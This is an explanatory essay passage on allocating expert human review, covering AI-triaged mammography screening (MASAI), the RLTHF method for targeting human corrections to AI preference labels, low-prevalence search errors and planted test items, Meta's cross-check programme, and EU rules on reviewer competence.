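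The first four rows of this table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last row comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
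| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are the closest measure of missed cancers, although some will have grown since the scan. The small difference in that row could be due to chance, but the trial met its target of showing that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher.

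The distribution of cancers explains why one reader was enough for most scans. Lång and colleagues report it for about 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A second radiologist assigned to the lowest-risk scans would rarely find a cancer. At 50 scans an hour, the rate that Lång and colleagues assume, finding one would take about 100 hours of reading, compared with about 17 minutes among scans with a risk score of 10.

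The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from allocating readers well, because the same software also marked suspicious areas. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis from January 2026, suggests that allocation mainly saves work. In the pooled studies where AI sorted scans by risk, detection stayed about the same, while 11% fewer women were called back for more tests. The marks may therefore explain many of the extra cancers detected in MASAI.

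The radiologists also knew each scan's risk score. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence them, so that they would miss fewer cancers in high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms over low-risk ones. The radiologists still used their own judgment. They had instructions to call back women whose scans were in roughly the riskiest 1%, except for obvious false alarms, but they called back only 39% of these women.

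A content platform can't copy the whole arrangement. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, so the trial doesn't show that a lay reviewer could have safely read the low-risk scans. Sweden also has a cancer registry, which eventually reveals many of the cancers that everybody missed, but a platform has no such record of the threats it failed to remove. Even in medicine, some outcomes remain unknown. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

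### Finding the labels most likely to be wrong

AI developers can allocate human labels in a similar way. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o choose the better answer in every pair in a dataset, then looked for the choices that were most likely to be wrong. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's choices and used it to calculate a margin for each pair:

margin = score of the answer GPT-4o chose − score of the answer it rejected

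A large positive margin means the choice fits the pattern of GPT-4o's other choices. A margin near zero means the reward model scores the two answers about equally. The method reverses any choice with a strongly negative margin, because that choice contradicts the pattern. People label the pairs with the next-lowest margins. The method then trains a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels it treats as reliable, and repeats the process.

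Xu and colleagues tested this on a dataset of chatbot conversations and a dataset of summaries. GPT-4o by itself agreed with the human preferences on 74.7% of the conversation pairs. After people had labelled 6% of the data, the reward model agreed on 89.6%. On the summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each targeted label raised accuracy about 16 times as much as a label for a randomly chosen pair on the conversations, and five times as much on the summaries.

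Language models trained on the resulting labels did slightly better than models trained entirely on human labels, according to an AI judge. Xu and colleagues think this is because their method filters out some of the noise in human labels.

The human labels also needed extra weight. In one test, Xu and colleagues added new human labels in each of five rounds without giving them extra weight, and kept the doubtful AI labels. Accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.8%. When they repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out many doubtful AI labels, accuracy reached 87.7%. A company that pays experts for a few hundred corrections may gain almost nothing if it mixes them into a huge set of ordinary labels.

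The method can miss consistent mistakes because it looks for choices that conflict with a pattern. If GPT-4o made the same mistake on every pair of a certain kind, the mistake would become the pattern, those pairs would have large margins, and the method wouldn't flag them. Xu and colleagues guard against this by also showing people a sample of the confident choices, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than ten pairs in 10,000. If 1% of the confident choices were wrong, ten random checks would find no mistakes about 90% of the time.

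The experiment also didn't use experts. The human labels came from the existing datasets, and success meant agreeing with those labels. The experiment shows that a small number of human labels can help a lot when the AI's mistakes are inconsistent enough to detect, but it doesn't show that the labels were right.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

Both methods are meant to give people a queue with a higher share of problems, which may also help them pay attention. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets in laboratory tests where at most one image in ten contains one. Targets in real work are often much rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026)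 puts the rate well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

This could make the worked example too optimistic. If a platform installs software that removes the obvious violations first, its reviewers will see fewer violations, and their 80% catch rate may fall even though they are just as skilled.

People may miss rare targets because they get bored. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention. People may also give up sooner when they rarely find anything. Neither making them wait before answering nor showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at solves the problem. Experiments with a second searcher have had mixed results.

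Planting test items helps. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among L-shaped figures in 250 images, 25 of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 more images with a T, and told the students after each one where it was, the students found more of the original 25 without raising more false alarms.

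The benefit didn't extend to targets that the researchers never planted. In another experiment, students looked for both T and O. When every planted image contained a T, they got better at finding T but not O. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. Students who saw planted images looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, but they didn't inspect more shapes before giving up. A moderator who sees many planted slurs may likewise get better at spotting slurs but not coded threats. The experts who choose test items therefore need to keep adding new kinds.

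Airports already use planted items. Software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and tells the security officer immediately if they spot it. Officers whose monthly score falls too low must retrain. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that these pictures may also help officers find real weapons, though students looking for letters aren't a close match for airport staff or moderators.

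Test items also help identify reviewers who score well on accuracy without reading anything. In the worked example, the ordinary reviewers are right about 94.9% of the time. A reviewer who passed every item unread would be right 99% of the time, because only 1% of items break the rules. A platform with a 95% accuracy target, like Cognizant's, would reward that reviewer and warn the ordinary ones. If the platform planted 50 violations, a typical reviewer would catch about 40, while the one who passed everything would catch none.

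Making violations seem common requires planting more of them. Raising their share of the queue from 1% to 5% would take about 420 planted items per 10,000 real ones, or 4% more work. It isn't clear that this would be enough to improve detection, because the students' planted images raised the share of targets from 10% to 25%.

### Extra review for important customers

A company can also allocate its best reviewers according to who posted an item, as Meta did in its cross-check programme. Meta normally removed a post once it decided the post broke its rules. If the poster was on a special list, the post stayed up until further reviewers had looked at it. These reviewers could apply all of Meta's rules, including exceptions reserved for specialised teams, such as the one for newsworthy posts.

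After the Wall Street Journal exposed Meta's cross-check programme in 2021, Meta asked the Oversight Board to review it. The board published its findings in December 2022, as Fortune (2022) reported. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* accepts that Meta had a real problem, because the company was trying to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day and even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day. It is reasonable to take more care to avoid the most harmful mistakes, such as removing a war reporter's post.

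But Meta had chosen the listed users largely for business reasons. They included entertainers and other "business partners", which the board understood to mean users likely to make money for Meta. It was less clear how journalists and civil society groups could get onto the list. Ordinary users' posts were much less likely than listed users' posts to reach somebody who could apply all the rules, so Meta judged them by a simplified version of its policy.

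The extra review was also slow, taking more than five days on average. In the meantime, people could see posts that Meta had already judged to break its rules, just when those posts were likely to spread fastest. The board noted that more posts might be entering the programme than Meta could review. Even a small shortfall can cause this kind of delay. If 120 posts arrive each day and reviewers can handle 100, new posts will face a five-day wait after 25 days, and the wait will keep growing.

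Cross-check was one-sided in the same way as the plan to send experts only flagged items. It could prevent acceptable posts from being removed, but it couldn't find violations that Meta had missed. Meta told the board that it preferred to leave too much up in these cases, partly because of the "perception of censorship". Meta didn't show the board that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. It could have found out by sending a random sample of ordinary users' posts through the same extra review and having independent experts judge both sets of decisions.

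The board made 32 recommendations. It wanted Meta to put users whose speech matters for human rights in a separate queue, so that they wouldn't compete with business partners for reviewers, and to hide the most harmful posts while they awaited review. Meta agreed, where possible, to separate the two groups and to use reviewers with the right language and regional knowledge. It refused to let users apply for a place on the list because it expected people to abuse the process.

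Meta also said that it let only a few people make decisions that depended on context because quality and consistency would suffer if larger groups of reviewers made them. It promised to expand the group only where it could first show good results. That condition is sensible, but it leaves most users dependent on rules that Meta itself considers incomplete.

In late 2021 Meta had also begun to select some posts for extra review based on their content. This is closer to what MASAI did, and it is fairer to ordinary users if the software can predict which first decisions are likely to be wrong.

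### What the law requires of reviewers

European law sets some requirements for who must do this work, but it leaves companies a lot of freedom. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Digital Services Act, which already applies, requires "appropriately qualified staff" to supervise how platforms decide users' complaints about moderation decisions. Platforms can't rely on automation alone to decide them.

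An expert can supervise decisions without making them. One who supervised 1,000 appeals in an eight-hour day would have less than 30 seconds for each, about what Miguel had at Cognizant. Meta's plan to keep experts in charge of appeals over disabled accounts fits the law's purpose better, if those experts have enough time.

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about skill. It requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This duty isn't in force yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to the law firm VdA, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

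The high-risk category includes AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement. It doesn't include ordinary content moderation or the labelling of training data, so this duty won't cover most reviewers in those jobs, even after 2027. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications will have to find competent people to oversee it, but the Act doesn't specify how many years of experience they need or how many decisions each may oversee.

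Developers who sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to evaluating the most capable models with teams that combine technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk. A team that tests whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, should include people who understand biology as well as people who know how to test models. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for developers of these models have applied since August 2025 whether or not they sign.
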